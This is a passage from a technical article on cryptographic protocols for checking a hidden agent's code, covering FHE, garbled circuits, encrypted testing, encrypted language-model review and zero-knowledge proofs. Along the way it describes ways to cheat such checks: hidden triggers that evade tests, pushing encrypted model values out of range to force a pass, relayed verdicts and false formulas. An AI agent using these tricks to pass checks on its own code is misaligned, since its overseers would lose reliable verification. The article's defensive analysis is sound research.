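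Viand and colleagues say that the noise in a result usually reveals little of practical importance about the computation. A token is an exception, because A only needs to know which output bits depend on the verdict and doesn't need to reconstruct the validator.

B can fix this by adding a fresh encryption of 0 with a lot of random noise to every bit it sends, which is called noise flooding. Adding 0 leaves the token unchanged, and B can make these encryptions by combining encryptions of 0 that A supplies in advance. In the example, B might add a random even number from 0 to 900 to each remainder. A bit that doesn't depend on the verdict then has a remainder between 0 and 901, and one that does has a remainder between 28 and 929. These ranges overlap almost completely, but about 3% of the remainders fall outside the overlap and still reveal whether the bit depends on the verdict. A real scheme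 adds noise so much larger than the noise it hides that the leak is negligible, but this requires larger ciphertexts. Bootstrapping the result before returning it can also provide circuit privacy if the procedure is suitably modified.

Noise flooding works only if A's ciphertexts contain no more noise than they should. If A had encrypted its second bit with a noise of 14 instead of 4, the verdict would have left a remainder of 98, and about 11% of the bits would have leaked. A could also cheat by sending a key that honest key generation would never produce.

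*Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE* (Ostrovsky, Paskin-Cherniavsky and Paskin-Cherniavsky, 2014) described the first FHE scheme that keeps B's circuit private whatever key and ciphertexts A sends. Its definition requires that B's reply reveal only the circuit's output on a single valid input, although A may cheat about which input that is.

Their construction adds several layers to an ordinary FHE scheme. B first evaluates the circuit, then uses an encrypted copy of A's key to decrypt the result inside a second encryption scheme that does have circuit privacy. This removes everything except the output. A further layer checks, also under encryption, that A produced its key and ciphertexts correctly. For this check, A must send encryptions of the random numbers it used and of every intermediate value. The last step shrinks the result to a manageable size. *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from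 Information-Theoretic Principles* (2022) notes that the construction depends on the internal details of a specific FHE scheme, so designers cannot add it to just any scheme.

The problem is easier if the parties share a random string that neither chose. A can then attach a zero-knowledge proof that its key and ciphertexts are well formed, and B can refuse to compute without one. As Ostrovsky and colleagues explain, B then needs only a scheme with circuit privacy for well-formed messages. But that privacy must hold for every valid key, not just for keys that A picked at random. The method van Dijk and colleagues proposed for their integer scheme does not meet this condition.

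### Old and borrowed verdicts

To stop A from reusing an old pass, B can choose a fresh random value for each run and have the circuit sign it along with the verdict. B accepts only the value for the current run, and only once. Random tokens have the same effect, as long as B never reuses them.

Fresh values don't stop A from passing off another agent's verdict as its own during the run. Suppose A's code would fail and C's would pass, and C has agreed to let A check its code. A forwards C's encrypted code to B as its own and forwards B's reply to C. C thinks the reply comes from A, decrypts it and returns the verdict, which A then sends to B.

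The circuit can prevent this by also signing the names of both parties. C then sees that the verdict concerns A and B, and refuses to return it. With tokens, B can hash each token together with the two names. A cannot replace the names, because it would have to know the token to compute the new hash. Neither repair works if C colludes with A, since A could then submit C's code.

### Proving which validator B ran

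bryjnar wanted a way for A to be sure which program B had run, but could not find one that satisfied both sides. Cryptography does have a general answer. B commits to its secrets and proves in zero knowledge that the encrypted result comes from running the agreed computation on A's ciphertexts. FHE with such a proof is called verifiable FHE. Applied to the tokens above, it works like this:

1. A and B agree on a public circuit, which takes A's code and some private settings of B's as inputs. For example, it might check that the code sends money only to accounts on a list, where the list is B's secret.
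2. B sends A a commitment to the settings, along with the hashes of the two tokens.
3. A sends its encrypted code. B evaluates the circuit, adds noise for circuit privacy, and attaches a proof that it did all this correctly with the committed settings and with tokens that match the hashes.
4. A checks the proof and decrypts the result only if the proof is valid.

Before decrypting, A now checks B's proof that the result came from running the agreed circuit on A's code, so B can no longer use A's answers to find the key. B could not give such a proof for the plain numbers 1, 769 and 768 that it sent in the earlier attack. Viand and colleagues show how to build a scheme of this kind from an FHE scheme with circuit privacy and a general zero-knowledge proof system.

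They also require B to prove that its private inputs lie within an allowed range. Otherwise B could follow the circuit exactly and still control the result. For instance, if the circuit multiplies A's data by one private number and adds another, B can set the first to 0 and the second to whatever result it wants. B could also choose an input so large that decryption fails, and if the client reacts visibly, B gets the signal it needs for a key-recovery attack.

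A learns more from the proof when more of the validator is public. B could hide the whole validator by making the public circuit a universal circuit, which takes a program as input and runs it. Viand and colleagues consider that this takes too much computation in most cases. A would also learn very little from the proof, only that B had used the program it committed to and had not sent a malformed ciphertext. The secret program could still test A's threshold.

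One way round this is for someone both parties trust to inspect the validator and sign the commitment to it. Another is for A to test the validator before submitting its real code. A could send two decoy programs that differ only in their threshold. If the verdicts differ, the validator is sensitive to the threshold, and A can withdraw. B cannot recognise the decoys because it sees only ciphertexts, and the commitment stops it from switching validators afterwards. Viand and colleagues suggest a similar use of commitments for a hidden machine-learning model, which a client first tests on inputs with known answers. Matching verdicts on the decoys are not conclusive, because the validator might react to the threshold only in some programs. Each test also gives A a bit of information about the validator, so B has a reason to limit the number of runs.

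A needs none of this if B is willing to publish the whole validator.

Proofs about FHE computations require a lot of computation. Viand and colleagues measured the overhead for a small example in which B multiplies A's encrypted data by one private input, adds another, and then floods the noise. They tried four proof systems and a trusted execution environment (TEE).

| Method | B's computing time | A's checking time |
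|---|---|---|
| FHE without a proof | 0.011 s | none |
| Rinocchio | 305 s | 0.153 s |
| Groth16 | 473 s | 0.002 s |
| Aurora | 3,750 s | 79 s |
| Bulletproofs | 3,957 s | 278 s |
| FHE inside a TEE | 1.1 s | not reported |

Groth16 and Rinocchio also needed a one-time setup, which took about eight minutes for Groth16 and 47 seconds for Rinocchio. With Groth16, producing the proof took roughly 43,000 times as long as the computation. The proof was quick to check, so B did nearly all of the work.

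Proving that an FHE computation was done correctly takes so much computation because proof systems and FHE use different kinds of arithmetic. Most proof systems work with numbers modulo a large prime, while FHE ciphertexts consist of polynomials with thousands of coefficients. A proof system has to express each polynomial operation as many operations of its own. It also has to cover the rounding steps that control the noise, which are especially awkward to express. *Batch, Pack, and Prove* (Cascudo, Costache and colleagues, 2026) adds that one of these polynomials can take up 100 to 600 kilobytes.

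Their own system works on the polynomials directly. They applied it to small neural networks that need between 48 and 192 multiplications of ciphertexts, and conclude that it could prove each network's computation in minutes on a single processor thread. They measured part of this time and estimated the rest. The earlier 2025 system they build on would have needed 25 seconds on 48 threads for one multiplication, by its designers' estimate. This is fast progress, but the networks are shallow, with at most two multiplications in a row. A validator that reads a whole program would usually need a far deeper circuit.

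Other researchers save time by computing, under encryption, a proof about the plain data instead of the ciphertexts. Cascudo and colleagues point out that the client, here A, then has to decrypt the proof before checking it. B could learn something from whether A accepts the proof, which brings back the problem A wanted to solve.

### Garbled circuits

The main alternative to FHE is the garbled circuit, a form of secure two-party computation. B scrambles the agreed circuit and sends it to A, which evaluates it on its own code. The two-bit validator from the example is small enough to show the whole procedure, because it is a single gate that outputs 1 only if both bits are 1.

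B picks two random labels for A's first bit (P0 and P1), two for the second bit (Q0 and Q1), and two for the verdict. B then encrypts a verdict label four times, each time under a different pair of input labels:

| A's bits | Labels needed to decrypt | Label inside |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | P0 and Q0 | Fail |
| 0, 1 | P0 and Q1 | Fail |
| 1, 0 | P1 and Q0 | Fail |
| 1, 1 | P1 and Q1 | Pass |

B shuffles the four ciphertexts and sends them to A. A needs the right label for each of its bits, but B must not learn which labels A receives, and A must not receive both labels for the same bit. Oblivious transfer makes this possible. For each bit, A sends B two public keys but knows the secret key for only one of them. B encrypts the 0 label with the first public key and the 1 label with the second, and A decrypts the label for which it has the secret key. To ensure A doesn't know both secret keys,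 B can require the product of the two public keys to equal a number that B chose.

If both of A's bits are 1, A receives P1 and Q1, which open only the last ciphertext, and finds the pass label inside. In a larger circuit, this label would help to open a ciphertext at the next gate. At the final gate, it can serve as the token. B sends A the hashes of the two verdict labels in advance, and A returns the label it finds. The protocol needs no signature inside the circuit, and it has no noise for A to study or FHE key for B to attack.

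Garbled circuits usually take far less computation than FHE because each gate needs only a few fast encryptions, but they need much more communication. Ostrovsky and colleagues observe that in the two-party protocols known at the time, B's message was at least as long as the circuit, whereas the reply in a good FHE scheme stays short however large the circuit is. B must also make and send a new garbled circuit for every run. A can see how B has connected the gates, so B should put its secrets in the private inputs and not in the wiring.

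The basic version assumes that B garbles the right circuit. A malicious B could garble one that tests A's threshold, and A would see only random-looking ciphertexts. For security against malicious parties, cryptographers require that neither party can achieve more than it could if a trusted intermediary took both inputs, computed the agreed function and handed out the results. (Most protocols make an exception for a party who receives its result first and then stops.)

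One way to meet this standard is cut-and-choose. B garbles the circuit 100 times, and A picks 99 of the copies at random. B reveals all the labels for those 99, so A can check that each contains the agreed circuit. A then evaluates the remaining copy. If B tampered with one copy, A fails to detect this only if that copy is the one left unopened, a 1 in 100 chance. In more refined versions, A evaluates several copies, and B's chance of cheating successfully falls exponentially with the number of copies. B's private settings stay secret because B supplies its input labels only for the copies that A evaluates.

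B could still cheat in the oblivious transfer. For one bit of A's code, B might offer a correct label for 0 and a useless one for 1, then learn the bit from whether A completes the evaluation or gives up. A can prevent this by splitting each bit into, say, 40 random bits whose sum is odd if the real bit is 1 and even if it is 0. If B spoils labels for only some of the 40, whether A gives up is independent of the real bit. If B spoils a label for all of them, A will almost certainly give up whatever the real bit is.

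## Running tests and language models on encrypted programs

The validator in the earlier examples only had to read two bits. To learn something useful about a real program, B can run it on test inputs, have a language model read it, or use a solver to search for an input that makes it misbehave. B can do any of these without seeing the code, although using a language model takes a lot of computation.

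### Testing a program one component at a time

Cai and colleagues describe a way for B to test an encrypted program while seeing more than its inputs and outputs. A divides the program into components and publishes a graph showing which component feeds which. A must write out any loops in full so that the graph never leads back to an earlier component. The components' contents and the values passed between them stay secret. The specification, which gives the correct output for each input, is public.

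Each component consists of a condition and a calculation. If the condition holds, the component outputs the result of the calculation. If not, it outputs a marker that means "does not apply", and later components ignore it. These six components come from an example in the paper:

| Component | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* is above 45 | *a* − 20 |
| 2 | *a* is from 35 to 45 | *a* − 5 |
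| 3 | *a* is at least 25 and below 35 | *a* |
| 4 | *a* is below 25 | 20 |
| 5 | *z* is above 30 | True |
| 6 | *z* is 30 or less | False |

Here *a* is the test input and *z* is the output of whichever of the first four components applied.

FHE hides data but not the function, so A has to turn each component into data. A can do this with a universal circuit, the same device that could hide B's validator. Its inputs are a description of the component and the data that the component works on. For a single gate with two input bits *x* and *y*, the description is four bits, one for each combination of inputs. The universal version of the gate computes

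*s*₀₀(1 + *x*)(1 + *y*) + *s*₀₁(1 + *x*)*y* + *s*₁₀*x*(1 + *y*) + *s*₁₁*xy*,

dropping any carry. Whatever *x* and *y* are, exactly one of the four products of *x* and *y* terms equals 1, so the formula picks out the matching bit of the description. The description 0001 gives an AND gate and 0111 gives an OR gate. If A encrypts the four bits, B can evaluate the formula without knowing which gate it is. A universal circuit for a whole component also has to route values between gates. Leslie Valiant showed in 1976 how to keep its size to that of the original circuit times a factor that grows only with the logarithm of that size.

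A test then runs as follows.

1. A encrypts the description of every component and sends B the ciphertexts, the graph and the public key.
2. B chooses a test input and sends it to A unencrypted. A encrypts it, keeps a record, and returns the ciphertext.
3. B evaluates a component on the ciphertext with the universal circuit and sends A the encrypted output.
4. A decrypts the output. If it is a final output of the program, A tells B the value. If it goes to another component, A tells B only whether the component applied.
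5. B works through the rest of the graph in the same way and compares the final outputs with the specification.

Suppose B tests the input 46. B learns that component 1 applied and that components 2, 3 and 4 did not, but the result, 26, stays hidden. B passes the encrypted 26 on to components 5 and 6. Component 6 applies because 26 is not above 30, and A decrypts the final output, False. (The paper's own walk-through arrives at True, because it compares the original 46 with 30.)

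B can see which components applied and so find parts of the program that no test has reached yet. Testers of safety-critical software routinely look for such gaps. B can also name a path through the graph and ask A for an input that follows it.

The same information can reveal A's secrets. B could try different inputs to learn that component 1 starts to apply just above 45, and could find A's payment threshold the same way. But A can refuse tests that probe the threshold, because A sees every test input and knows in advance which algorithm generates the inputs. A could not do this in the signed-verdict protocol, where A could not tell what B was asking.

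### Preventing cheating during the tests

If B encrypted the test inputs with A's public key, which might seem simpler, B could pass off an encrypted intermediate value as a test input. Suppose the program also had a component that adds 5 to a test input and outputs the sum as a final result. B could give this component the ciphertext of the intermediate value 26 and claim it was a new test input. A would decrypt the output and report 31, and B could subtract 5 to learn the hidden value.

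Cai and colleagues prevent this by having A encrypt all the inputs. When B asks A to decrypt something, A checks that each input to the component is either one that A encrypted or an earlier output that B obtained properly. A also repeats the homomorphic evaluation and refuses to decrypt if the result differs from B's. This protects A's secrets, but A has to do as much computation as B.

A can cheat too, by reporting True when the decrypted output is False. B can catch this by adding a second layer of encryption.

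1. B picks a secret key for an ordinary cipher. Working under FHE, B encrypts the program's output with this key.
2. A removes the FHE layer. This leaves a ciphertext that A cannot read, and A returns it.
3. B decrypts it with the secret key and compares the result with what A reported.

If B chooses a suitable cipher, A can't make a ciphertext that matches a false report, because A doesn't know B's key. With the simple bit-flipping cipher described at the start of this article, A could flip the same bit in both the reported output and the ciphertext, and the two would still match. A cipher that scrambles a whole block of bits together, such as AES, prevents this.

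The check creates a new risk for A. Because A can't recognise what it is decrypting, B might submit an encrypted piece of A's code instead of a program output. A therefore decrypts B's ciphertext but sends only a commitment to the result, which Cai and colleagues compare to a sealed envelope. B then reveals the secret key, and A uses it to confirm that the ciphertext contains the program output. If it does, A opens the commitment. A can't use the key to cheat, because the commitment has already fixed A's answer. B needs a new key for the next check. B can use the same procedure to confirm that A encrypted the test inputs correctly.

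### Letting others repeat the check

A and B exchange all these messages in public. The record also contains the encrypted program, the algorithm that generated the tests, and the random seed it used, so anyone can repeat B's work. Evaluating the same circuit on the same ciphertexts always gives the same result, so a mismatch shows that B computed something else. Running the test generator with the recorded seed shows whether B chose the right tests and drew the right conclusion from them. B therefore can't fail a good program or pass a bad one by misreporting its own part of the work.

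An outsider still cannot decrypt anything and has to rely on B's checks of A's answers. The record can expose one dishonest party but not two who work together, because A could report false outputs that pass every check if B told A the secret keys in advance.

### What the tests miss

A pass applies only to the inputs that B tried. If a program misbehaves on one input in a million, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding the problem. If A designed the program to misbehave only when it receives a particular 64-bit code, random tests have practically no chance of finding the problem.

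The graph helps B find some hidden triggers. If a trigger has its own component, B will notice that no test reaches that component and can ask A for an input that does. But B cannot see inside components, so A can build the trigger into one that B's tests use all the time. B could insist on very small components, which leave less room to hide anything, but the graph would then reveal more of the design. Cai and colleagues point out that even an ordinary graph can reveal that A used a well-known component, if B recognises its shape.

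Their paper reports no running times.

### A language model that reads the encrypted code

A language model might notice a suspicious passage in the code that no test would trigger. Researchers have already built private inference systems, which run language models on encrypted text. These systems are meant to hide cloud users' prompts from the model provider. The user encrypts a prompt, the provider runs the model on it, and the user decrypts the answer. To check an agent, A would encrypt the agent's code as the prompt and B would act as the provider. But B needs the answer, so B would have to add a step that turns the encrypted answer into a pass or fail token, which the systems described below do not include.

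A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. In Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, each list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplying the lists by fixed numbers, called weights, and adding the results. The systems below use CKKS, the FHE scheme for approximate arithmetic, which can pack 32,768 numbers into one ciphertext and process them all at once.

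CKKS can only add and multiply, but a language model also needs other functions. One of them is softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1. The model uses these proportions to decide how much attention each token should pay to the others. Softmax involves exponentials and division, which the encrypted version has to replace with polynomials, and a polynomial is a good approximation only over a limited range. One way to keep the scores within a small range is to compute the softmax of smaller scores first and then scale up, using the identity

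softmax(2*x*)ᵢ = softmax(*x*)ᵢ² / Σⱼ softmax(*x*)ⱼ².

For example, the scores 0 and 2 have the softmax values 0.119 and 0.881. The system can first halve the scores to 0 and 1, which have the softmax values 0.269 and 0.731. Squaring these gives 0.072 and 0.534, and dividing each square by their sum gives 0.119 and 0.881. These multiplications add noise to the ciphertexts, so the system also has to bootstrap them repeatedly.

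### How long the model takes to read a program

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Themis, a system that uses this softmax method. With a 128-token prompt, Themis ran all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B in 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100 GPU. Without encryption, the same GPU would need a small fraction of a second. The researchers also adapted THOR, an earlier system designed for the much smaller model BERT. Their adaptation took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware.

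Most of the improvement came from preparing the weights differently. The server has to convert the weights into CKKS's format before multiplying them with ciphertexts. The THOR version needed 425,984 converted pieces per layer and could rarely reuse them. Themis arranges the data so that one converted piece works with many ciphertexts. For one layer, this cut the time for packing and converting weights from 30.33 seconds to 1.07 seconds.

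At about ten tokens a line, 128 tokens is only a dozen lines of code. A program of 12,800 tokens, or over a thousand lines, would take Themis about ten hours if the time grew in proportion to the length.

The true figure could be much higher. The model computes an attention score between each token and every token before it, so a program 100 times as long has about 10,000 times as many scores. In a typical layer, attention took 1.40 of Themis's 11.12 seconds. If attention took 10,000 times as long and everything else 100 times as long, the model would need about five and a half days. Themis also used 58.9 GiB of the GPU's 80 GB of memory for only 128 tokens, so a longer program would need more GPUs or a different arrangement of the data. But a longer prompt could make better use of each converted weight, which would save some time.

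Better software has already reduced these times. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a compiler that automatically divides an encrypted computation among several GPUs. With this compiler, Llama-3-8B processed 128 private tokens and 2 public ones in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. At the single-GPU speed, 12,800 tokens would take a little over two and a half hours, again assuming that time grows in proportion to length. TurboFHE also ran THOR's BERT program on one A100, an older GPU, 24.5 times as fast as THOR's designers had reported.

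Eight GPUs ran encrypted Llama-3-8B less than four times as fast as one, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones and the GPUs have to exchange data. *Cerium* (2025), which describes an earlier multi-GPU framework, classifies encrypted Llama-3-8B as a terabyte-scale workload. TurboFHE was up to 1.24 times as fast as Cerium on the same task.

These times cover only reading the prompt. The model can then produce one token, which is enough for "pass" or "fail". If B wants the model to reason about the code before it decides, each new token has to pass through all 32 layers. An ordinary language model saves its intermediate results for earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. In *Cachemir*, Yu, Soto and colleagues (2026) developed a KV cache for encrypted data. By timing the parts of the computation separately and adding them up, they estimate that Llama-3-8B would take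 1.61 minutes per token on one A100, with a 64-token prompt and a total length of 512 tokens. At that speed, 500 tokens of reasoning would take more than 13 hours.

The cache also takes up a lot of memory. Yu and colleagues put it at around 17 GB for 1,024 tokens, so a 12,800-token program would need over 200 GB, in addition to the hundreds of gigabytes for the converted weights.

| System | Task with Llama-3-8B | Hardware | Time |
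|---|---|---|---|
| THOR, adapted | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 1,651.9 s |
| Themis | Read 128 tokens | One H100 | 366.4 s |
| TurboFHE | Read 128 private and 2 public tokens | One H100 | 94.5 s |
| TurboFHE | Read 128 private and 2 public tokens | Eight H100s | 25.3 s |
| TurboFHE | Read 128 private and 2 public tokens | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 s |
| Cachemir | Write one token | One A100 | 97 s (estimated) |

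The first two rows are directly comparable because they use the same model, prompt, encryption settings and hardware. The other systems use different encryption settings and methods, so their times show only the general scale.

### What private inference leaves unprotected

Fan and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server, so a malicious B could still ask the model about A's payment threshold. Proving that B ran the agreed computation would take far more time than the inference itself.

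Themis also treats the model's weights as public, which undermines the reason for using FHE here. If A may know both the model and the question, A needs only to run the model on its own code and prove the result to B. Running the model under FHE makes sense when B wants to keep the model or the question secret, but B would then need circuit privacy, which Themis does not claim to provide. Yu and colleagues aim to keep the weights secret from the client, but they assume that both parties follow the protocol.

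The polynomial approximations can also be badly wrong when values inside the model fall outside the range they were designed for. Fan and colleagues set this range by measuring the values on ordinary text and widening the result by a factor of 1.2. They acknowledge that some inputs may still produce values outside it. A cloud customer has no reason to cause this, but A might. A could write code that pushes the values out of range and try variations on its own copy of the model until one produces a pass. B would not notice, because the values are encrypted. Even when A is honest, source code may produce different values from ordinary text.

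The approximations seem accurate enough within the expected range. Fan et al. found that replacing the original functions with polynomials raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 12.67 to 12.79 on a small sample of 1,016 tokens. They ran this comparison without encryption and did not report perplexity for the encrypted model. In a separate test, the encrypted model gave the expected next token in all three runs. You et al. report a relative error of only 0.00035 in the final layer's output.

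### Sharing the computation between A and B

A and B can also run a language model through secure two-party computation, but using garbled circuits alone would be impractical because of the amount of data sent. Llama-3-8B does about 8 billion multiplications per token, or about a trillion for 128 tokens (roughly a dozen lines of code). Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes roughly 250 AND gates, and a common garbling method sends 32 bytes per gate. By this rough estimate, B would have to send A about 8 million gigabytes to check that much code.

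Practical systems combine several techniques, often including secret sharing, which splits each number into two random-looking parts. For example, party A might hold 52 and party B might hold −45, which add up to 7. They multiply this hidden 7 by B's secret weight of 3 as follows.

1. A encrypts 52 with a homomorphic scheme and sends the ciphertext to B.
2. B multiplies it by 3, subtracts a random number, say 100, and returns the result. A decrypts it and gets 56.
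3. B multiplies its own part by 3 and adds the 100 back, which gives −35.

The new parts, 56 and −35, add up to 21, which is 3 × 7. A does not learn the weight, because the 100 hides it, and B does not learn the 7. A decrypts the result at every step, so noise never builds up and the parties don't need bootstrapping. For functions such as softmax, they use other sub-protocols, including the oblivious transfer described earlier.

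The disadvantage is that A and B have to exchange data throughout the computation. Fan and colleagues list Iron, BOLT and BumbleBee as examples of this approach and name communication as one of its main sources of overhead. Yu and colleagues write that such systems can be faster than FHE over a local network but put a considerable load on the client. A would therefore need a good connection to B and a fairly powerful computer, whereas with FHE it only has to encrypt its code and decrypt the result.

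PUMA, another system, runs the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Its designers reported in 2023 that it took around five minutes to generate one token. Yu and colleagues classify it as a three-party protocol, so A and B would have to find a third party that wouldn't collude with either of them.

These systems also assume that everyone follows the protocol. In the example above, A could change the hidden number from 21 to 22 by adding 1 to its part of the result. A could turn a final verdict from fail to pass in the same way, so B would need extra checks on every part that A contributes.

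### Asking a solver

For some properties, B can use a much simpler program than a language model. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies it. *Privacy-preserving SAT Solving*, the abstract of a conference talk, describes a method for two parties, each with a secret formula, to find out whether both formulas can be true at once without learning anything else about each other's formula.

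A's formula would describe what its program does, and B's would describe the behaviour B wants to rule out. Suppose *p* means that the program pays someone and *l* means that the recipient is on an approved list. A's program pays exactly when the recipient is on the list, so A's formula is "*p* if and only if *l*". B wants to rule out payments to anyone else, so B's formula is "*p* and not *l*". B's formula is true only when *p* is true and *l* is false, but A's is false in that case. No values of *p* and *l* satisfy both formulas, so the code passes.

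If A's program also pays whenever it receives a threat, *t*, its formula becomes "*p* if and only if *l* or *t*". Both formulas are then true when *p* and *t* are true and *l* is false, so the code fails. The parties learn that such a case exists but not which one.

Unlike passing a set of tests, a pass here covers every input the formula describes. It would rule out a trigger that depends on a 64-bit code, even though B never tried that code.

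The method uses a version of DPLL, a classic algorithm that assigns a value to one variable, works out what follows, and goes back to try the other value if it reaches a contradiction. An ordinary solver's steps depend on the formulas, so anyone who watched the steps could learn something about the formulas. The private version runs inside a two-party computation and is "oblivious", meaning its visible steps don't depend on the secret formulas. It therefore has to do work that an ordinary solver would skip.

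A short formula needs only simple operations on bits, far less work than the trillion multiplications of a language model. But the number of combinations doubles with every variable, and DPLL's running time also grows exponentially in the worst case. The talk abstract gives no timings. B also has to express the property as a precise formula, which is possible for "never pays an account outside the list" but not for "negotiates in good faith". Because the formulas have a fixed size, a pass covers a program's loops only up to some maximum number of rounds.

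A can also cheat by submitting a formula that doesn't describe its program. For example, "*p* and not *p*" is never true, so it can't be true together with any formula of B's, and A would pass every check. B could catch this by first checking whether A's formula can be true at all. But A could leave out only the cases in which its program misbehaves, and B would have no way to notice. B therefore needs a proof that A derived the formula from its actual code. The talk abstract treats this as a task for zero-knowledge proofs, with A proving that the program translates into the formula while keeping both secret.

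## Zero-knowledge proofs that hidden code passes a public check

If B publishes its validator, A can run it on its own code without encrypting anything and then prove that the code passed. Let *s* be A's source code, *V* the public validator, and *c* now A's commitment to the code, made with a random number *r*. A proves this claim:

A knows some *s* and *r* such that Com(*s*; *r*) = *c* and *V*(*s*) = pass.

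Everyone can see *c* and *V*, but only A knows *s* and *r*. The messages all go one way:

1. A picks *r*, computes *c* and publishes it.
2. A runs *V* on *s*. If the code passes, A uses *s* and *r* to compute a proof and publishes that too.
3. Anyone who wants to deal with A runs a public checking procedure on *c*, *V* and the proof, and the procedure accepts or rejects.

A can compute the challenge itself by hashing its own first message, as in the version of Schnorr's proof that outsiders can check, so B doesn't have to send one. A therefore computes the proof once for all its partners, whereas it had to repeat the signed-verdict protocol for each of them.

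A runs the validator and B checks a proof of the result, so B no longer needs FHE or a signing key and has no secret to protect. B also sends A nothing, so it can't swap in a different test, hide data in a signature or use A's answers to recover a key. However, A can now study the validator. A also loses some privacy, because anyone who sees the proof can tell that the code behind *c* passed, whereas outsiders can't tell this from a log of the signed-verdict protocol.

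### What the proof guarantees

Besides zero knowledge, the proof has two standard properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means if A's code passes and A follows the procedure, B accepts. Soundness, as *zk-Agreements* (2025) defines it, means nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can produce an acceptable proof of a false statement, except with negligible probability.

Soundness alone is too weak here, because with some commitments, such as Pedersen commitments, a matching *s* and *r* always exist. With the small numbers used earlier for Schnorr's proof, Com(*s*; *r*) is the remainder when 2ˢ × 13ʳ is divided by 23. If A's program is the number 3 and *r* is 4, the commitment is 6. Program 5 with *r* = 10 also gives 6, as does every other program for some *r*. If program 3 fails the validator and program 5 passes, some passing program still matches A's commitment.

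B therefore needs a proof of knowledge, which guarantees that anyone who can produce an acceptable proof can also produce a matching *s* and *r*. To find the second pair, A would have to know that 13 = 2⁷ modulo 23. Finding that exponent is easy with numbers this small but infeasible with large ones. With large numbers, A can know only one program that matches *c*, so that program must be the one that passed.

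To establish zero knowledge, cryptographers describe a simulator, a procedure that writes the kind of imitation discussed earlier from public information alone. If A could run the simulator, A could forge proofs, so the simulator needs an advantage that A lacks. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) gives its simulator the secret numbers behind the system's public parameters. The system therefore needs a trusted setup, in which somebody generates the parameters and then destroys the secret numbers, because A could use them to prove false claims. Usually many people generate the parameters together, and the result is safe if at least one of them destroys their share. Transparent proof systems avoid the problem by using parameters with no secret behind them.

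### How a check becomes a set of equations

Most proof systems accept only statements about addition and multiplication modulo a large prime. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) describes the required form as a fixed network of addition and multiplication gates. So a validator written in an ordinary programming language must first be translated into equations.

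Suppose A's program pays a fixed amount *m* to a fixed account *a*, and the validator requires that the account is number 3 or number 7 and that the amount is from £0 to £7. The first condition is one equation:

(*a* − 3)(*a* − 7) = 0.

The second condition needs more work, because "at most" is neither addition nor multiplication. A writes the amount in binary and proves that three bits are enough:

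*m* = *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂, with *b*₀(*b*₀ − 1) = 0, *b*₁(*b*₁ − 1) = 0 and *b*₂(*b*₂ − 1) = 0.

The last three equations force each *b* to be 0 or 1. If A pays £5 to account 7, the bits are 1, 0 and 1, and all the equations hold. Further equations compute the commitment from *a*, *m* and *r* and require the result to be *c*. Without these, A could satisfy the other equations with numbers unrelated to its program.

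A missing equation can make the proof worthless. If the programmer forgets *b*₁(*b*₁ − 1) = 0, A can set *b*₁ to 50 and the other two to 0, and an amount of £100 passes. *zkFuzz* (Takahashi, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls such a circuit under-constrained. An over-constrained circuit may reject programs that should pass. B therefore has to check both that the validator tests for the right thing and that the equations match the validator.

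A real validator produces far too many equations to check one by one. Proof systems combine them into statements that two polynomials are equal, and test each statement at a single random point. Two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the degree is a million and the point is a random 255-bit number, a false statement passes the test with a probability of about 1 in 2²³⁵. A has to commit to the polynomials before learning the point.

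Programmers do not have to write the equations by hand. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues built a generator that turns a program's execution on a simple processor into a circuit (*Succinct Non-Interactive Zero Knowledge for a von Neumann Architecture*, 2014). *Cheesecloth* (2023) describes an encoder of this type, which takes a public program and a step limit and produces equations that a valid private input satisfies. If the public program is the validator and the private input is A's code, this works for any validator that finishes within the limit. *Cheesecloth* itself uses such methods for the opposite purpose, to prove that a program has a vulnerability without revealing it. But A has to prove every instruction the validator executes, which can take a very long time.

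### Checking a finished proof instead of searching for one

A can avoid most of this work by doing the hard part of the analysis beforehand. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in 1997. In his scheme, a programmer attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety policy. The recipient checks the proof before running the program and doesn't need to trust the programmer. Finding such a proof may take hours of computing and some ingenuity, but checking it is mechanical. Unlike Necula's programmer, A has to hide the program from the recipient. A can still search for a proof in the ordinary way on its own computer, and then prove in zero knowledge only that the finished proof is valid.

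Such proofs can come from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Taint analysis, for example, marks sensitive data and follows it through the code. If *x* is a card number and a later line sets *y* to *x* + 1, the analysis marks both. The program fails if a marked variable can reach an instruction that sends data out. Because the analysis tracks marks rather than values, it covers all inputs at once. It is also conservative and may fail a safe program, such as one with a suspicious instruction in a branch that never runs.

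Fang, Darais and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Knowledge Static Program Analysis*, prove the outcome of such an analysis without revealing the program. They tested two analyses with different proof systems:

| Analysis | Program | A's proving time | Size of proof | B's checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control flow | 2,000 lines | 1,738 s | 128 bytes | 0.0014 s |
| Tainting | 12,800 lines | 406 s | 282 kilobytes | 66 s |

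The second system needs no trusted setup, but its proof was over 2,000 times as large and B took about a minute to check it. A could prove something about every line of a fairly large program in under seven minutes, whereas the encrypted language models described earlier took from half a minute to half an hour to process about a dozen lines.

Static analysis is hard to translate into equations. In *Static program analysis for IoT risk mitigation*, Deng, Liu and colleagues designed a programming language to make this easier, and an analysis for the specific dangers they were looking for in network control programs. An agent written in an ordinary language would first need to be translated into theirs.

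### Proving that no bad case exists

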